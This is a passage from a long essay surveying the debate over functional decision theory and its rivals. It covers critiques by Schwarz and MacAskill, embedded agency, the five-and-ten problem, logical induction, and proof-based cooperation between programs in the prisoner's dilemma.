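Schwarz's broadest charge is that Yudkowsky and Soares write as if everyone agreed that CDT and EDT are both faulty. But they open their paper by noting "substantial disagreement" about which of the two is better. They claim that followers of each theory earn less than followers of the other in some well-known dilemmas. They then move quickly from this claim to treating both theories as faulty, a step causal decision theorists reject.

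Yudkowsky and Soares treat EDT inconsistently. Schwarz complains that they fault EDT over simple medical cases, even though Ahmed and Huw Price have argued convincingly that such cases would have to be highly unusual. In the 2017 text, Yudkowsky and Soares agree. They call the smoking lesion problem "badly confused", say that EDT can "rightfully claim abuse", and recommend that philosophers abandon the problem. Yet in their abstract they list outperforming EDT on this problem as one of FDT's successes.

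They put more weight on a case called XOR Blackmail. An agent has heard a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. An honest and infallible predictor finds out whether the rumour is true and predicts how she would respond to a letter asking for $1,000. He sends the letter only if either there are no termites and she would pay, or there are termites and she wouldn't. An EDT agent who receives the letter pays, because paying is evidence that she will lose only $1,000 and refusing is evidence that she will lose $1,000,000. CDT and FDT agents both refuse, because paying doesn't get rid of termites. The tickle defence doesn't help EDT here, since the EDT agent pays even if she knows her own mind perfectly.

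In *Cheating Death in Damascus*, Levinstein and Soares (2020) make a similar case more cautiously. They call CDT and EDT the leading contenders and say that both "face counterexamples". They also contrast choosing the best physical act with choosing the best output of a decision function, which is the description of FDT that Schwarz had asked for. In one of their new counterexamples, the act they call optimal is causally dominated, as one-boxing is in Newcomb's problem. CDT never recommends a dominated act, so a causal decision theorist will deny that this one is optimal. Soares's collaboration with Levinstein, a philosopher, didn't remove this disagreement or convert Levinstein to FDT. Bentham's Bulldog first counted Levinstein as a supporter of FDT but later corrected himself.

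### What "FDT" was meant to cover

FDT's supporters can complain of misreadings too. In the *MIRI/OP exchange about decision theory*, Carlsmith said he had been treating FDT as an updateless version of CDT. Bensinger replied that he and his colleagues had meant it as an umbrella term for theories like UDT. They meant it to cover any theory on which the agent identifies with her algorithm and is updateless, whether she evaluates her options with CDT's counterfactuals or EDT's conditional probabilities.

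Carlsmith's reading was natural, since the paper's formula uses Pearl's do-operator. Yudkowsky and Soares mention an evidential version of FDT only in a footnote, and they promise "one simple and coherent decision rule" in their abstract. Bensinger conceded that the paper had not made the broader meaning clear and had "brushed a lot of the interesting details under the rug". He said the aim had been to start bridging the gap with mainstream philosophers, and that a version closer to CDT had seemed easier to explain.

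His reasons for not using the name UDT were that it seemed less likely to catch on and had come to refer to many different things. Soares recalled that Dai's objection to causal-style graphs was also one reason Dai declined to be a co-author. The new name then caused similar confusion, because some researchers began using it only for versions of UDT that resemble CDT.

MIRI's researchers didn't fully agree on what "FDT" covers either. Demski thought that FDT might or might not be updateless, and that without updatelessness it was basically Yudkowsky's timeless decision theory. Bensinger didn't think the term was meant to be that broad. The difference affects what FDT recommends, because timeless decision theory refuses to pay in counterfactual mugging. Bensinger also suspected that people around MIRI count theories differently from philosophers, and might see about eight theories in ten decision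 algorithms where a philosopher would see two. An outsider who criticises "FDT" may therefore be right about one version and wrong about another, and couldn't be expected to know this from the paper.

Schwarz does change one detail of the transparent-boxes case. In his version, the predictor fills box B if she predicts that the agent will take one box. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, she fills it if she predicts that the agent would take one box *on seeing it full*. FDT recommends taking one box if box B is full and both if it is empty. Under Schwarz's rule, the predictor would be right about an agent who follows FDT whether she filled the box or left it empty, so his description doesn't settle how much the agent gets. Under Yudkowsky and Soares's rule, the agent gets the million.

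### Whose output changes

Critics also disagree about what an FDT agent supposes when she considers an act. Schwarz says she supposes that FDT recommends it, and therefore that every FDT agent who ever faced the same problem did it too. Bentham's Bulldog says she supposes that her own algorithm outputs it. The Procreation case depends on Schwarz's reading, because the son has to suppose that his father's decision would change with his own.

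Some of what Yudkowsky and Soares write supports Schwarz. They say that an agent who imagines refusing blackmail should imagine a world in which FDT is the kind of theory that refuses. But their formula is narrower, because it refers to FDT's output when the inputs are the agent's own probabilities, graph and observations. Followers of FDT with different beliefs or desires supply different inputs.

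Their analysis of the smoking lesion shows how this works. The lesion makes people like smoking, so the graph includes one output for an FDT agent who likes it and another for an FDT agent who doesn't. When the agent considers smoking, she changes only the output for someone with her own tastes. Similarly, a father with different memories from his son supplies different inputs, and the formula doesn't imply that their decisions vary together unless the graph includes a further connection between them. This makes Procreation a less certain counterexample than it seems. But FDT's supporters can't insist on identical inputs in every case. They want a predictor's prediction to vary with the agent's choice, and few predictors have an exact copy of her.

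Schwarz wonders why Yudkowsky and Soares have the agent suppose something mathematically impossible, when she could instead suppose that she is the kind of person who does A in this problem, which is possible. He says that they give no reason. The 2017 text does discuss a similar proposal, in which the agent imagines using a different decision function. Yudkowsky and Soares object that the predictor examined her actual function, so she would also have to imagine that function behaving differently, which is again impossible.

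Their objection doesn't work if she supposes that she has *always* been a different kind of person, because the predictor would then have examined that person. Schwarz's proposal could therefore handle Newcomb's problem without impossible mathematics. It has more trouble with two agents who came to reason alike independently, on opposite sides of the universe. If one had always been different, the other would still have been the same, so neither would have a reason to cooperate. FDT recommends cooperating there, which may be why its proponents wanted a supposition that involves impossible mathematics.

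## Ideal reasoners versus agents that are programs inside the world

An agent using FDT has to suppose something about the output of her own decision function. In most academic decision theory, the agent has no need to do this. She starts with a list of options and flawless probabilities, and the theory doesn't describe the brain or machine that does her thinking. MIRI's researchers think this leaves out part of the problem, because the agents they care about are programs running on hardware inside the world those agents are trying to change.

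### The ideal reasoner

The usual model gives an agent a list of acts and states, and assumes that her probabilities are coherent, meaning they obey the axioms of probability. So if A implies B, she must be at least as confident of B as of A. Every proposition implies every logical truth, so she must be certain of all logical truths, however long their proofs. Philosophers call this logical omniscience.

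*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of the claim that the 87,653rd digit of pi is a 7. If the claim is true, it follows from any statement, including 1 + 1 = 2, so a coherent agent must be as sure of it as she is that 1 + 1 = 2, even if she has never calculated the digit.

No person meets this standard, but there are serious arguments for it. Pettigrew sets out the two main ones in *Logical ignorance and logical learning* (2020). The Dutch book argument treats probabilities as betting prices, so that someone who is 90% confident of a claim should pay anything under 90 cents for a ticket worth $1 if the claim is true. If her probabilities are incoherent, a bookmaker can offer her a set of bets, each at a price she accepts, that together lose her money in every possible world. The accuracy argument is that for any incoherent set of probabilities,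 some other set is closer to the truth in every possible world.

The standard is also harmless in the simple cases where people first used it. Someone estimating a coin's bias from twenty tosses can easily see how the hypotheses and the evidence bear on one another. Declan Smithies goes further in *Ideal Rationality and Logical Omniscience* (2015), arguing that rationality requires omniscience about logic, though not about empirical facts. On a view like this, a student who is unsure of a complicated logical truth may have done nothing foolish, but she still falls short of the ideal.

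MIRI's researchers see a use for idealized models. Soares and Fallenstein want an ideal that practical methods can approximate. In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) imagine a programmer complaining to a theorist that nobody could ever run her model. The theorist replies that she doesn't intend to run it, and that it helps her understand something that also happens in programs people can run. Demski and Garrabrant side with the theorist, but they object that the standard ideal assumes away the things they want to understand.

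### An agent that is part of its environment

Demski and Garrabrant explain the difference with two characters. Alexei is playing a video game. The game is a function that turns button presses into pictures, and he can hold all of it in his head, along with every other game he might be playing. He never has to think about himself, because he isn't in the game. Emmy lives inside the environment she wants to improve. No screen or controller separates her from it, and she is too small to store a complete model of it. She is made of the same kinds of parts as everything else, so she can alter herself, and other things in the world can copy or predict her.

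They call agents like Alexei "dualistic" and agents like Emmy "embedded". Their main example of a dualistic agent is AIXI, a mathematical model by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter. AIXI considers every environment that a computer program could generate, gives more weight to those with shorter programs, and takes the actions with the highest expected reward. No computer program could generate AIXI, so AIXI can't be part of any environment it considers.

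The same assumption causes trouble for CDT. The graph for a CDT agent represents her act as a single point. Soares and Fallenstein observe that an accurate description of a machine has no such point, only transistors whose combined behaviour we call an act. They imagine an agent that might overheat, where some actions take more computation than others. There is no obvious way to represent this danger in a graph that leaves out the transistors. A causal decision theorist could add a point for the temperature, and Soares and Fallenstein think graphs of this kind can probably handle the problem. But someone has to know in advance which physical details matter, and CDT includes no method for finding out.

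Demski and Garrabrant see a deeper problem with the idea of choosing the best option. An ideal agent compares the outcomes of her acts as if the world were a function and she could try each act as an input. But Emmy will perform only one act, and that act is itself a fact about her environment. If she knows enough about herself, she may work out which act it is before she has finished choosing.

### The five-and-ten problem

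In the standard illustration, an agent that cares only about money chooses between a $5 bill and a $10 bill. It knows its own program, and knows that it will get whichever bill it takes. It spends a long time looking for proofs of sentences of the form "if I take $5, I get x, and if I take $10, I get y", where x and y can each be $0, $5 or $10. If it finds such a proof with x greater than y, it takes the $5. Otherwise it takes the $10. One would expect it to find no proof that $5 is better, and so to take the $10.

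Given enough time to search, it takes the $5. Let P be the sentence "if the agent takes $5, it gets $5, and if it takes $10, it gets $0". The argument runs as follows:

1. Suppose P has a proof. The agent will eventually find it, and because $5 is more than $0, it will take the $5.
2. The first half of P is then true, since the agent takes $5 and gets $5.
3. The second half is true as well. In formal logic, "if X, then Y" is false only when X is true and Y is false. The agent doesn't take the $10, so "if it takes $10, it gets $0" counts as true.
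4. So if P has a proof, P is true. The agent can prove this too, because steps 1 to 3 use only facts about its program and the payoffs.
5. By a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955, a formal system that can prove "if P has a proof, then P is true" can also prove P.
6. P therefore has a proof. The agent finds it and takes the $5.

In symbols, where □ means "it is provable that", Löb's theorem is:

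□(□P → P) → □P

Everything the agent proves is true. "If I take $10, I get $0" is true only because the agent won't take the $10, and it won't take the $10 because it has proved the sentence. Demski and Garrabrant call this a "spurious proof". Thinking longer wouldn't help the agent, since the proof contains no mistake to discover.

A philosopher may reply that nobody recommends choosing by conditionals of this sort. Gibbard and Harper's version of CDT uses counterfactuals, and "if I took the $10, I would get $10" seems true whatever the agent actually does. I think this reply correctly identifies the problem, but it doesn't explain how to fix the program. A programmer still has to specify how the agent should evaluate the counterfactual. If the agent can prove it won't take the $10, it must evaluate a supposition that contradicts what it can prove. There is a separate dispute about whether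 such suppositions have any definite meaning.

Simpler repairs work only in part. For example, the agent could look for short proofs first and act on whatever it proves about both bills. It would then take the $10, because the proof that each bill is worth its face value is very short. But if someone rewrites the payoff rule in an equivalent form that is harder to analyse, the spurious proof can become the shortest one.

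Adding uncertainty doesn't reliably help either. An agent that is 95% sure it faces this problem can make the same mistake when it reasons about that case. If it allows for hardware faults, it may come to associate taking the $10 with being broken, like the agent in Yudkowsky and Soares's cosmic-ray case.

Another repair is to make the agent occasionally try each act at unpredictable moments, so that it learns from experience what happens when it takes the $10. This works for the two bills, but Demski and Garrabrant describe a job interview where it fails. The interviewer can read an applicant's program and wants a security guard who won't steal. She may still hire an applicant who would steal only as a rare random experiment. After such experiments he will think stealing is profitable, but she won't hire him if he plans to do it routinely.

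Soares and Fallenstein describe a version of UDT that avoids the trap when it reasons about itself. It goes through the possible outcomes from best to worst and adopts the first policy that it can prove leads to that outcome. If it could prove that it won't adopt a certain policy, it could also prove that this policy leads to the best outcome, since anything follows from a false supposition. It would then adopt the policy, contradicting the proof. So if arithmetic is consistent, no such proof exists, and the algorithm picks the policy with the best outcome it can prove.

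But this guarantee covers only the algorithm's reasoning about itself. Suppose the algorithm is used to find the best output for a program that always prints "Low", where the outputs "High", "Medium" and "Low" are worth 3, 2 and 1. It may answer "Medium". It can prove that the program never prints "Medium", so any conclusion follows from supposing that it does. The algorithm also needs to know whether a proof exists, which no computer can determine in every case.

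The example matters to Demski and Garrabrant because people take the $10 without difficulty, but nobody can yet write down what people are doing when they choose. They aren't worried that future machines will take the wrong bill. The answer looks obvious from outside, but anyone who asks which agent would do best has already divided the world into an agent and everything else. Demski and Garrabrant think most of the difficulty lies in making that division, which an embedded agent has to do from inside the world.

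### Logical uncertainty

Logical omniscience makes the problem worse, because a logically omniscient agent who knows her own program already knows what she will do. Most real agents have the opposite problem of logical uncertainty, which means they can know a program's code without knowing what it will print.

The statistician I. J. Good discussed this in 1950, long before MIRI existed, and in 1967 the philosopher Ian Hacking found a way to weaken the Dutch book argument. The argument condemns bets that lose money in every possible world, so it depends on which worlds count as possible. If only logically possible worlds count, the argument requires agents to be logically omniscient. Suppose someone is 90% confident that the 87,653rd digit of pi isn't a 7, and pays 89 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it isn't. If the digit is a 7, she loses her money in every logically possible world. But as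 Ellery Eells pointed out in 1990, to exploit her the bookmaker needs only to know a piece of arithmetic that she doesn't. Hacking proposed counting every world that the agent hasn't yet ruled out, including some that are logically impossible. She hasn't ruled out worlds where the digit isn't a 7, and she wins in those, so her bet is reasonable.

In 1964 Haim Gaifman formalised what it means for probabilities over logical sentences to be coherent. In 2004 he tried to accommodate limited reasoners by requiring coherence only among the sentences that someone is working with. Both his proposal and Hacking's allow uncertainty about unproved claims, but they give less guidance on how confident someone should be in a particular claim before she has a proof.

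Demski and Garrabrant explain why an agent can't solve this problem by starting with rough probabilities for mathematical claims and updating them whenever someone proves a theorem. By Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, no computable set of probabilities agrees with everything that follows from a sufficiently rich theory. So none of the agent's starting hypotheses is correct, and her probabilities can swing wildly as she learns more theorems.

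Garrabrant and colleagues proposed a different approach, which they call logical induction. It treats a reasoner's probabilities as prices in a stock market. Each sentence has a share that is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 50 cents corresponds to a probability of 50%. The market runs day after day while a slow process proves theorems, and traders buy and sell at the day's prices. A trader exploits the market if there is a limit to how much it could lose but no limit to how much it gains. The prices meet the criterion if no trader whose strategy a computer can carry out in polynomial time exploits them. (Polynomial time means that the computation required grows no faster than some fixed power of the day's number. Computer scientists use it as a rough test of whether a method is efficient.)

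For example, suppose the market keeps charging 50 cents for "the nth digit of pi is a 7" as n grows. A trader who notices that about one digit in ten is a 7 can sell these shares every day and steadily make money. To avoid being exploited, the market has to settle on a price near 10 cents. If there were a quick way to calculate the digits, some trader would use it, and the prices would have to match the actual digits.

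A computer can calculate prices that meet the criterion. For any single trader, one can find prices at which it will not trade. The algorithm combines many traders into one, adds more of them each day, and sets prices at which the combined trader will not trade.

Garrabrant and colleagues collected seventeen features that people had wanted in a good reasoner about logic. They designed their algorithm to have only two of them: a computer can calculate its probabilities, and no efficient trader can exploit those probabilities. They then proved that ten more follow. The algorithm's probabilities become coherent in the limit. It learns patterns among mathematical claims, often long before it could check them. It also has accurate beliefs about its own beliefs, without the usual paradoxes of self-reference, and trusts its later judgement more than its present one. The researchers take this as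 evidence that resistance to exploitation captures part of what good reasoning is, since so many desirable features follow from it, just as many desirable rules of probability follow from the demand to avoid a Dutch book.

The algorithm doesn't meet Gaifman's requirement that someone who sees more and more instances of a universal claim should approach certainty that it is true. No computable method can meet this requirement and also be coherent in the limit. The algorithm also doesn't choose which questions to think about, and it uses computing power very inefficiently.

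Garrabrant and colleagues call logical induction "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". Its guarantees hold only in the long run, with little indication of how long that might be. A reasoner could assign absurd probabilities for the first billion days and still meet the criterion. So probabilities for unproved claims can have a principled basis, but logical induction doesn't determine which probabilities someone should use for a decision tomorrow.

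### When to stop thinking

Pettigrew develops Hacking's idea without a market. He requires an agent's probabilities to be a weighted average of the worlds she hasn't ruled out. In one example, she has opinions about three sentences, A, B and C, and hasn't noticed that C is the sentence "A or B". She hasn't ruled out any of the eight combinations of true and false, so any probabilities are permissible, even ones on which C is less likely than A. Once she notices what C is, four combinations remain, and the probability of C must be at least as high as those of A and B, and no higher than their sum. If she then learns that A and B can't both be true, the probability of C must equal that sum.

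This seems to excuse laziness, since someone who never thinks about logic rules nothing out. Pettigrew answers with a theorem of Good's: an agent should expect to do at least as well if she gets free information before deciding. Working something out is seldom free, but it is worth doing if the expected benefit exceeds the cost. Suppose someone offers her an even $10 bet that a certain digit of pi is odd, and she thinks this is 50% likely. If she bets without calculating the digit, she expects to gain nothing. If she calculates it first, she can accept only when she will win, so the offer is worth ½ × $10 = $5 to her. She should therefore calculate the digit if doing so costs her less than $5.

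Pettigrew uses the same rule to argue for the traditional ideal. An agent with unlimited computing power can work things out without effort, so she ought to know every logical truth. Gathering evidence about the world would still take effort, so she needn't know every empirical fact. He therefore treats logical omniscience as a requirement of rationality only for such an agent.

Pettigrew lets the agent assign C any probability before she notices what C is, whereas a logical inductor learns from its record with similar sentences. But Pettigrew has a rule for when to think harder, which logical induction lacks. Applying that rule also takes calculation, because the agent has to estimate whether a calculation is worth doing.

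He also leaves open how people get from one logical fact to the next. Skipper and Bjerring take up this question in *Bayesianism for non-ideal agents*. They object that some earlier proposals replace logical omniscience with another idealisation about logic, while others give up too much of the logical ability that people do have. Elga and Rayo (2021), in *Fragmentation and logical omniscience*, represent a single state of mind by several sets of probabilities, each of which guides the agent in different circumstances. As the agent's attention shifts, new batches of obvious logical information become available to her, and she can maximise expected utility with whichever set is active.

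Not all philosophers accept that people who seem ignorant of logical facts really are. In a 2026 blog post, Schwarz explains some of this apparent ignorance as ignorance about words. Someone who knows how warm it is, but not how the Fahrenheit scale works, may say that she doesn't know whether it is warmer than 50 degrees Fahrenheit. Similarly, someone may doubt that a dodecahedron has twelve faces only because she doesn't know what "dodecahedron" means. This explanation is convincing for unfamiliar words but harder to apply to the 87,653rd digit of pi, because someone can understand every word in the question and still have no idea of the answer.

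Computer scientists have studied similar limits as bounded rationality, which concerns how an agent with limited time, memory and computing power should reason. Garrabrant and colleagues relate their work to Herbert Simon's writing on the subject and to Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald's research on metareasoning, or reasoning about which calculations are worth doing. They also credit the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who argued in 2013 that any account of logical uncertainty has to consider how hard problems are to compute. They follow this advice by restricting their traders to polynomial time.

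In 2012, Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring defined an embedded agent's intelligence by imagining a vastly intelligent designer who chooses which agent to put into the world. This lets the agent be limited, but Demski and Garrabrant object that the designer has no such limits. The theory still depends on someone who can survey the world from outside, which an embedded agent can't do when it has to decide how to think.

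### Good advice for the wrong agent

UDT also assumes something close to an ideal reasoner. Demski and Garrabrant show UDT's appeal with a card game. Alice draws a card that is equally likely to be high or low, and may show it to Bob. Bob then states his probability, p, that it is high, and Alice loses p² dollars. If she draws a low card, she loses nothing by showing it. But if she always showed low cards, Bob would know that any hidden card was high, so she would lose a dollar on every high card, or 50 cents on average. If she never shows a card, Bob says 50% each time and she loses 25 cents. Under UDT, she keeps the low card hidden, because never showing a card has the lower average loss.

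To choose this way, Alice must have foreseen everything she might observe, which she can do because only two cards are possible. With ten yes-or-no observations, she might see 1,024 different combinations, and with two acts to choose from there are 2 to the power of 1,024 policies, far more than she could compare one by one. Demski and Garrabrant add that a real agent must be able to think of possibilities that her earlier self never considered, so her earlier self didn't know enough to make every decision for her.

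Garrabrant raised a puzzle about this in the *MIRI/OP exchange about decision theory*. He partly believed that an ideal reasoner should identify with her algorithm, be updateless and use EDT. But he also thought that for anyone else, "naively pretending you are an ideal reasoner leads to catastrophe". For example, an ideal reasoner already knows the answers to arithmetic questions, so she can safely take any bet on them that looks good by her own probabilities. Someone who bets as freely on guesses will lose to anyone who has calculated the answers.

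The puzzle also bears on the dispute between CDT and EDT. Demski said in the same exchange that an agent who learns from experience will often end up doing the same thing under either theory. In Newcomb's problem, an EDT agent learns to take one box if the predictor knows better than she does what she will choose. Otherwise she learns to take both, by the reasoning of the tickle defence. Demski thought a CDT agent would learn the same behaviour, since no experiment could show her that her choice doesn't cause the prediction, though he admitted that this relies on contentious assumptions about how CDT agents learn. Garrabrant thought the theories recommend different actions because real agents have odd gaps in their knowledge, including their knowledge of themselves. He denied that methods for coping with these gaps are mere hacks, since having such gaps is part of being an embedded agent.

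Demski named the puzzle "Scott's Paradox", after Garrabrant's first name, and expected better concepts to dissolve it. He thought that a true ideal of rationality should be sound guidance for embedded agents, so an ideal that is dangerous to follow must be the wrong one. He offered logical induction as an example of what he called "realizable ideals", because it has proven guarantees and could run on a large but finite computer. The aim is reasonable, but logical induction meets it only in part. It covers beliefs but not decisions, and an agent that relied on its early probabilities would have no protection from the catastrophe that Garrabrant described.

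In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, MacAskill holds that the best decision procedure, including the one to code into an AI, is a messy set of shortcuts. Even when he calculates an expected value himself, he considers only a few of the acts and states he thinks possible, because considering them all would take years.

MacAskill is very likely right that a good program will be messy and rely on shortcuts, and the inefficiency of logical induction supports him. Demski and Garrabrant can accept this, since they never proposed running their ideal reasoner. But someone still has to decide which messy program is best, and MacAskill would have that person compare the programs' causal expected utilities. To do so, she needs probabilities for what each program will do. She usually can't work out exactly what a program will do, even with its code in front of her, so she faces logical uncertainty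 too.

Soares and Fallenstein considered what to do if nobody solves these problems before people can build machines smarter than themselves. The builders might have the machine work out which decision theory humans would want if they had longer to think. But the builders would first have to trust the machine to make that decision well, and Soares and Fallenstein weren't sure anyone yet understood decision theory well enough to justify even that trust.

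## What each side counts as a rigorous theory

Each side finds the other's theories imprecise. Hilary Greaves, an Oxford philosopher who favours CDT, told the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours in an interview that the literature on functional, timeless and updateless decision theory lacks the "precision and rigor" of work on CDT and EDT. She couldn't tell whether it contained a competitor to CDT and EDT or "just some intriguing ideas" that might one day lead to one. She didn't object to new theories as such, since she had just said that Wedgwood's replacement for CDT and Arntzenius's variants of the standard theories had something going for them.

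MIRI researchers Soares and Fallenstein (2015) argued in *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings* that the standard answers in the literature can't be used to describe an idealised decision procedure. Philosophers expect a theory to define its terms and give a determinate verdict in each case, and they often want a representation theorem too. Researchers in agent foundations, the mathematical study of idealised artificial agents, want a program whose behaviour they can prove theorems about.

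### What Joyce's theorem proves

A representation theorem shows that anyone whose preferences satisfy certain axioms ranks options as if by expected utility. The utilities are derived from the preferences. Suppose Ann would most like a week in Rome and least like a week at home, and we assign these utilities of 1 and 0. If she is indifferent between a guaranteed week in Paris and a lottery with a 70% chance of Rome and a 30% chance of home, Paris has a utility of 0.7. If she instead preferred Rome to Paris, Paris to home, and home to Rome, no numbers could represent her preferences. The axioms rule out patterns like this.

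Joyce's theorem of 1999 covers preferences that involve suppositions. It starts from two rankings, one of how much the agent would like something to be true if something else were, and one of how likely she thinks it would be. If both obey his axioms, her evaluation of an act A takes this form:

U(A) = Σ P(w ‖ A) × u(w)

Here w runs over the ways the world might be, and P(w ‖ A) is the probability of w on the supposition that she does A. The double bar can stand for different kinds of supposition. The formula gives EDT if P(w ‖ A) is ordinary conditional probability, and CDT if supposing A means holding fixed whatever A doesn't cause. The theorem therefore gives both theories the same foundation, and choosing between them requires a further argument for one kind of supposition.

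Yudkowsky and Soares claim that Joyce's representation theorem for CDT also applies to FDT, because the two theories differ only in the constraints they put on suppositions, and Joyce left those constraints open. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz doubts that the theorem applies to FDT. He would like to see a representation theorem for FDT but considers one optional.

### Supposing that mathematics is false

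FDT relies on counterpossibles, because an agent considering an act she won't choose has to suppose something mathematically false. Schwarz knows of no good model of such suppositions.

Mathematicians do make impossible suppositions when they prove something by contradiction. To prove that there is no largest prime, for example, they suppose that there is one, multiply all the primes together and add 1. The result leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by any of them, so it would have to be a prime larger than the largest. Mathematicians accept everything that follows from such a supposition, including contradictions. But every statement follows from a mathematical falsehood. If FDT's suppositions work the same way, then box B would be empty if FDT recommended two-boxing, but it would also contain a million dollars and, in Schwarz's example, a round square.

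On the usual philosophical account of counterfactuals, due to Robert Stalnaker and Lewis, "if X were so, Y would be so" is true if Y holds in the possible worlds most like ours where X holds. Arithmetic is the same in every possible world, so every counterpossible about arithmetic comes out true and none can guide a choice. Some philosophers add impossible worlds to the account, but they then have to say which of those worlds are most like ours. In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, MacAskill tries to imagine the nearest world where 6288 + 1048 isn't 7336. Because the laws of nature depend on mathematics, he arrives at a world with no atoms or electrons, and so nothing of value. Yudkowsky and Soares instead want the agent to imagine an ordinary world in which a predictor has left a box empty.

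Schwarz next objects that supposing a false sum makes an agent's probabilities incoherent. An agent who supposes that the sum is 3159 presumably remains certain of the basic rules of arithmetic, since she could hardly calculate anything if she weren't sure whether 0 equals 1. But those rules imply that the sum is 7336. She is therefore certain of the rules while rejecting something they imply, which violates the axioms of probability.

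Suppose that FDT recommends B in one problem and B′ in an unrelated problem. When the agent supposes that FDT recommends A in the first, may she still assume that it recommends B′ in the second? If not, FDT could recommend an act in one problem because of the benefits of a different act in another. Schwarz adds that philosophers understand suppositions about particular events at particular times fairly well, but he thinks we would have no good model for general suppositions about what FDT recommends to anyone, anywhere, even if such suppositions were possible.

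These objections explain why Schwarz thinks Joyce's theorem doesn't carry over to FDT. He says FDT conflicts with the first two points in the theorem's statement. The first is that an agent's probabilities must stay coherent when she supposes something. The second is that whatever she supposes must become certain, so P(A ‖ A) = 1. FDT violates the second in Blackmail. To evaluate refusing, the agent supposes that FDT recommends it. On that supposition, the blackmailer probably never makes a demand, so she probably never refuses one, and the probability of refusing is low instead of 1.

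Yudkowsky and Soares have a partial answer to the first two objections. They begin with a formula containing a "true" operator, which would revise an agent's probabilities to fit any logical sentence she supposes to be true, but they admit that it isn't clear how to define such an operator. They replace the formula with a graph in which the function's output is a variable like any other. The agent sets this variable and recalculates whatever the arrows from it lead to. She never works out what else would follow if arithmetic were different, so her scenarios contain no round squares. Her probabilities can also stay coherent, as long as the graph leaves out the axioms that contradict the value she set. Yudkowsky and Soares compare her hypothetical scenarios to notes on scratch paper, because she uses them to choose and doesn't believe them.

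This answer makes Schwarz's third objection more pressing, because the arrows now determine what changes and what stays fixed, and nobody has a method for drawing them. It also doesn't justify the appeal to Joyce. Yudkowsky and Soares could meet his second condition by applying the theorem to the proposition "FDT returns 'refuse'" rather than to the act of refusing, but they would still have to show that supposing this proposition leaves an agent with coherent probabilities about everything she has opinions on, including arithmetic.

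### A promissory note

MacAskill calls FDT "not a new decision theory so much as a promissory note" because he thinks the missing account of suppositions leaves it without clear advice even in Newcomb's problem. The predictor needn't model anyone's reasoning and might know only that Scots tend to take one box and the English two. Or she might paint the transparent box green because she knows that green is your favourite colour and you will find it hard to leave the box behind. On the most natural reading, FDT treats these as mere correlations and recommends two-boxing. Its defenders could say that the prediction depends on the agent's decision even here, but without an account of this dependence no one can check whether it does.

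Demski suggested to MacAskill that Yudkowsky and Soares could accept two-boxing in such cases. This would make FDT more definite, but MacAskill thinks the theory would lose much of its motivation, since people usually favour one-boxing because the predictor is reliable, whatever method she uses. He also sees no sharp line between a lesion and a predictor. One could start with a physical process that merely correlates with one-boxing and gradually make it more like an agent who reasons about you. At some point, a tiny physical change would switch FDT's recommendation from two boxes to one.

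MacAskill's most basic objection is that there may be no fact about which algorithm a physical object is running. He imagines a foreign calculator that shows a minus sign exactly when ours doesn't. If the sign means the same thing there as here, the foreign calculator works out the sum and then flips the sign of the answer. If it means the opposite there, the two calculators run the same algorithm and differ only in notation.

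This example is less damaging to FDT than it looks. On either interpretation, the same sum determines what both calculators display, and FDT needs only that kind of dependence. A predictor whose model of you printed "one" for "two" and "two" for "one" could still predict you accurately. But MacAskill has a more troubling version. On most accounts of physical computation, a single process runs a great many algorithms at once, so part of the US economy might happen to have the same structure as FDT's algorithm. An agent who supposes that the algorithm has a different output would then have to imagine a different economy too, though the economy has nothing to do with her choice.

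Bentham's Bulldog considers replacing counterpossibles with correlations to get definite answers. The agent would ask what to expect if she learned that her algorithm returns "one box". Standard probability theory can handle that question, but the answers differ from the ones FDT is supposed to give. Suppose the predictor looks only for a gene that is common among two-boxers. Learning that her algorithm takes one box would be evidence that the agent lacks the gene, so the revised theory recommends one-boxing. For the same reason, it recommends not smoking in the smoking lesion problem.

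The agent could count only correlations with other algorithms, which would exclude the lesion. Bentham's Bulldog then changes the case so that an algorithm checks for the lesion and makes people who have it less healthy and more likely to smoke. The revised theory again recommends not smoking, and he concludes that the repair turns FDT into an updateless form of EDT. That is a serious problem for the 2017 paper, which lists the recommendation to smoke among FDT's successes, but much less of one for Dai, who already hopes to manage with conditional probabilities, or for Garrabrant, who favours EDT.

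### Cooperation by proof

Work on agents that read each other's programs comes closest to what agent-foundations researchers mean by rigour. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) studies a single round of the game in which each program receives the other's source code before choosing. Earlier researchers had found a program, which Barasz and colleagues call CliqueBot, that cooperates if its opponent's code is identical to its own and otherwise defects. It can't lose to a defector, but it is brittle, because two CliqueBots that encode programs differently will defect against each other. A program could instead simulate its opponent, but if both programs do this, neither simulation finishes.

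FairBot cooperates if it finds a proof in Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers, that its opponent cooperates with it. Otherwise it defects. Arithmetic can describe programs and proofs because both can be encoded as numbers. If the axioms prove only truths, no opponent can exploit FairBot, since it never cooperates with a program that defects against it.

FairBot's behavior against another FairBot is less obvious, because each cooperates only if it finds a proof that the other cooperates. Let A be the sentence "the first FairBot cooperates" and B the sentence "the second FairBot cooperates". As before, □ means "it is provable that".

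1. From the programs' definitions, □A → B and □B → A. Each cooperates if it can prove that the other does.
2. So if A and B are both provable, both are true.
3. A proof of "A and B" yields a proof of A and a proof of B.
4. Therefore □(A and B) → (A and B), and arithmetic can prove this.
5. By Löb's theorem, arithmetic can then prove "A and B". Both programs find the proof and cooperate.

Vladimir Slepnev first proved this result, in an unpublished draft. Löb's theorem makes cooperation possible here, though it also causes the agent's mistake in the five-and-ten problem. The programs cooperate, even though mutual defection looks just as consistent at first, because FairBot defects by default and cooperates only if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate. By the same argument, a program that cooperated by default and defected only if it could prove that its opponent would defect would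 end up defecting against itself.

The proof works even if the two programs look different. FairBot cooperates with versions of itself written in other programming languages, and even with some that use different axioms. But it also cooperates with CooperateBot, which always cooperates and so could be safely exploited. Barasz and colleagues therefore designed PrudentBot, which cooperates only if it can prove that its opponent cooperates with it and defects against DefectBot, a program that always defects.

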